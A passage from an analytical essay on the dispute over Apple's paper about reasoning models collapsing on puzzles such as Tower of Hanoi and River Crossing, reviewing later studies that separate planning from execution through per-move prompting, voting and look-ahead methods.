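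The Chinese room is an odd choice here, because following a rulebook step by step is what Apple asked the models to do when it put the algorithm in the prompt. If success at that wouldn't show understanding, failure is poor evidence that the models lack it.

Shojaee and colleagues also ask how anyone could expect a model that can't reliably carry out sequential steps to write complex code. But writing a program and simulating it by hand are different skills, and good programmers often make mistakes when they simulate a program by hand. Khan and colleagues found the same difference in models. With access to Python, o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o both solved River Crossing with up to five pairs. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one trip, then every position reachable in two, and so on until it finds a solution.

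They then tried 20 pairs with a four-seat boat. GPT-4o rejected a full search as infeasible, used a plausible rule of thumb, and produced a complete but invalid solution without detecting the error. O4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it ran a simulation, found the mistake, and switched to a "paired-couples" method that worked. Khan and colleagues conclude that the collapse Apple reported measures an "agentic gap", in which the models can reason but lack the means to act on their reasoning.

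These experiments are better than the Lua test, because o4-mini had to find and repair a fault in its own plan. But they come from only three ChatGPT conversations, and the hardest case is easier than it looks. With four seats, repeatedly taking two pairs over and bringing one back moves 20 pairs in 37 trips. A full search was also feasible, although Khan and colleagues accept GPT-4o's judgement that it was not. Efimova proves that a solver can ignore who is paired with whom, find a solution by counting people, and assign the names afterwards. Counted that way, the puzzle has only 122 legal positions. In the test with tools, Khan and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the three-pair puzzle, whereas Apple's models had failed it with two seats.

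Whether to allow tools depends on what you want to find out. Chan, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, asks why a discussion of AGI should consider the language model alone when ordinary chatbots already come with a code interpreter. He is right if the goal is to judge what an AI system can do, because a test without tools will underestimate it. Apple wanted to know what the model can do by itself, so it was reasonable to forbid tools.

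### What changed in Apple's conclusion

The end of the revised abstract omits the words "crucial" and "true", so it no longer hints that the models' reasoning might be fake. That hint was the part of the original abstract that Mowshowitz had most reason to complain about.

The rest of the abstract is nearly as strong as before. It still reports a "complete accuracy collapse" and says the models have limitations in exact computation, a claim the Checker Jumping experiment supports. The paper's conclusion also still suggests "fundamental barriers", although the added experiments test only the same generation of models on the same puzzles.

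## Later experiments: planning, execution and what models do now

Even after Apple's revision, it was unclear whether the models had failed at planning the moves or at executing them. Four studies published between July 2025 and March 2026 help to separate the two, because in each the models had to do only part of the task.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail on tall towers because the answer is too long, they should do better when they write only part of it at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this in July 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Apple had not tested. They kept Apple's prompts almost unchanged but asked for a fixed number of moves per request, with each request starting from the position the model had just reached. They ran ten trials for each tower height from three to ten disks.

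The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the tallest towers, which counts against the theory that models give up because the work is tedious, since no single request required much work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the model fails because of the puzzle's structure, not the length of the output. They are right that length can't be the whole cause, but the rest of their conclusion doesn't follow, because the eight-disk tower takes 255 moves however many requests they are spread over, and a mistake in any request still ends the attempt.

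In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a record of the moves. They did worse, and struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without making progress. It looks like they failed to stick to a plan, although each copy also had to work out the current position from its partner's latest moves.

Gemini did much better on River Crossing, where Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 trips, and had little trouble with two-seat boats. A two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across, so the two-seat tests seem to include the three-pair puzzle on which the models Apple tested collapsed. That collapse was Apple's best evidence of poor planning, and a model released the same year apparently didn't have that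 weakness. The result also supports Greenblatt's bet that untested models would do better, though o4-mini, one of the models he named, had repeatedly failed River Crossing without tools in tests by Khan and colleagues.

Gemini had the most difficulty with three-seat boats, and did worst with five pairs. That puzzle takes only 11 trips, but the solver has to search for them, whereas the 100-pair puzzle can be solved by repeating one routine. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to a narrow zone with few solutions between two easier regions. But one of those easier regions consists of puzzles with a three-seat boat and more than five pairs, which have no solutions by their own rule.

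The success rates are rough because they come from one model and ten trials per setting. Even so, the contrast between 11 trips and nearly 200 is hard to explain by length.

### Supplying the plan

In September 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested execution by itself in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. If "drive" is 40 and "alone" is −15, the total after both words is 25. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary holds all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

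Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps H that it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it can complete one of about 693 steps equally often. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short questions can hide a lot of progress for this reason.

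The formula also confirms that a constant error rate can't explain Apple's results. With an error rate of 1 percent per move, a model would solve the eight-disk tower 8 percent of the time, which is close to what Apple found. But it would solve the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, only 73 percent of the time, and Claude almost always solved it. Claude's error rate must have risen as the tower grew.

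Sinha and colleagues saw error rates rise too, even though they had supplied the plan. They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with one word per turn and no reasoning text. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the accuracy of the best model, the largest Qwen3 tested, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent on each step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

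To find out why, the researchers gave models a fake record of their own earlier answers, planted a chosen share of errors in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so a long context reduces accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes by making more of them. Using a larger model reduced the effect of the record's length but not the effect of its errors.

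The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers over likely continuations. It may also be because the earlier reasoning text disappears from the record between turns, so the model starts each turn afresh.

Self-conditioning is therefore a poor explanation of Apple's collapse. Apple focused mainly on reasoning models, and it failed a reply at the first illegal move, so later mistakes didn't affect the score. Errors in the reasoning text could still have spoiled the final list of moves, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether errors spread within a single reply. The harm from length alone fits Apple's results better, although it was slight over 100 turns for the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested.

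The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their error rates were constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude one in 1,900. The reasoning text made a large difference on this task. DeepSeek's V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while R1 managed more than 100. Apple had compared the same two models and found that both scored zero on the largest puzzles.

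Adding numbers is easier than solving Tower of Hanoi because the model has only one total to track and can add the numbers in any order, or in principle many at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a chain of matrix multiplications, where order matters. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, and reasoning text again helped substantially.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They argue that the models must have known the plan because they followed it correctly for many moves. This is convincing for Tower of Hanoi, where Claude often got about 100 moves into the ten-disk solution, but not for River Crossing, where the first mistake came as early as move 4.

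### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model from OpenAI, and made a separate call to it for every move. Each call contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure:

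1. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model replied with its move and the new position, and the surrounding program passed these on to the next call.

Since the model gets roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, it would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million moves. The program therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct move wins with probability

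1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole tower. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a small lead is enough:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance of solving 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need little extra voting.

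The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the model made some mistakes repeatedly. The program reduced these by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long replies were often a sign of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting before the correct answer won, because the model kept reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaking the bottom disk for the top one.

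When the model made one move at a time in the preparatory tests, its error rate stayed about the same as the towers grew. This is the most useful finding for the argument about Apple's paper because it shows that a single move is no harder on a taller tower. The rising error rate in Apple's experiment therefore probably came from having to produce so many moves in one reply.

This also helps explain the earlier failures. Apple supplied the procedure but asked for the whole solution at once. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split up the solution but still asked for several moves per request. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure and asked for one move per request, and their model made few enough errors to solve the eight-disk tower most of the time, even without voting. The comparison is loose because the three groups used different models.

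The experiment is weak evidence that the model can reason, because the program divided up the task, stored the position, supplied the strategy and corrected the mistakes. A few lines of ordinary code could also apply the same two rules. Meyerson and colleagues set aside whether models really think, and say they tested execution, not insight. But they did show that a model can be competent at every step of a task it would have almost no chance of finishing alone.

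### The hard steps in Checker Jumping

The same method doesn't work on every puzzle. In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbe applied it to Checker Jumping as well as Tower of Hanoi in *LEAD*. Both list Apple and the Swiss university EPFL as affiliations. They put the solution strategy in the prompt, allowed no tools, and required the model to write out the board after every move.

Using one call per move again let the models solve larger puzzles. It also worked better than letting the model make as many moves as it could before starting a fresh reply from the current position. So the model benefits from making each move in isolation, not just from keeping replies short. Extra context could even do harm, as models did worse on a Checker Jumping puzzle when Pushkin and Abbe asked them to solve a tiny one first as a warm-up in the same reply.

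On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was below 8 percent on every move. On Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting increases the error rate on such moves, because it favours the most common answer. By the formula above, if the model gets a move right 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, voting until one answer leads by three picks the correct answer 23 percent of the time.

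In most of these errors, the model chooses the right move but miscopies the board. O4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The disks in Tower of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbe suspect that numbering the checkers would help too, but they didn't try it.

Their own remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead. If eight answers for the next move all agree, the program accepts that move. Otherwise it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from a few earlier ones, and takes a vote on the disputed move based on these sequences. A miscopied board often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, where the model may notice the mistake.

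| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

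With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. This doesn't look like a collapse beyond a certain level of complexity, since a model that had reached the limit of its reasoning at 15 should also fail at 16. A few awkward boards could easily produce the pattern. Different models also found different moves difficult, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the puzzle.

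LEAD needs a lot of compute: o4-mini used about seven million tokens to solve a 195-move puzzle. Miscopied boards probably don't explain Apple's own Checker Jumping result, where the models collapsed at four checkers of each colour, because that board has only nine spaces and so no long rows to miscount. Why those models failed a 24-move puzzle even when given the algorithm remains unexplained.

### Reasoning models in late 2026

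Nobody seems to have published a test of how the strongest models of late 2026 do on Apple's four puzzles without tools. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses all four puzzles, but it tests T5 and GPT-2, small models from years before the dispute. After training on the puzzles, these models could solve Tower of Hanoi only with one disk. So there is still no public data to support Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5 and later models.

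Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, accepts that newer models get further but doubts that they have learned the algorithms. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", the limit of how far a model's training lets it follow a series of steps. He thinks newer models have extended this limit unevenly, mostly by drawing on more examples. GPT-5's long sums fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that applies a general method and makes fewer slips, so longer runs alone can't show which explanation is right.

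By Mowshowitz's principle, a failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, but a success shows that it has one, unless it remembered the answer. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nobody had found the solution before, so the model can't have memorised it. Bubeck told Quanta that the model reasoned its way to it as a person would, without software to check its proof.

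The result is strong evidence against the "fundamental barriers" that Apple's researchers suggested, at least if those barriers were supposed to stop this kind of model from solving hard, unfamiliar problems. Kambhampati might answer that the model combined familiar pieces of reasoning, as he thinks these systems generally do. But mathematicians also build proofs from familiar pieces, and choosing pieces that solve an open problem is planning by any ordinary standard.

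A 2026 model's performance is much weaker evidence about the models Apple tested, since it can't show what Claude 3.7 Sonnet or R1 could do in early 2025. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in summer 2025, soon after Apple's paper, which makes it hard to believe that models of that generation were generally unable to reason. But Apple hadn't tested those models either.

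A proof also doesn't show that a model can carry out a thousand moves without a mistake. A model looking for a proof can abandon a bad idea and repair a faulty step, and it needs to succeed only once. In Apple's test, every move in the final list had to be legal, and each failed attempt lowered the score. A model could be very good at finding proofs and still miscount a row of checkers. To know whether the latest models can apply an algorithm reliably, which is what Linzen asks of them, someone would have to run them on the puzzles many times and count the failures.
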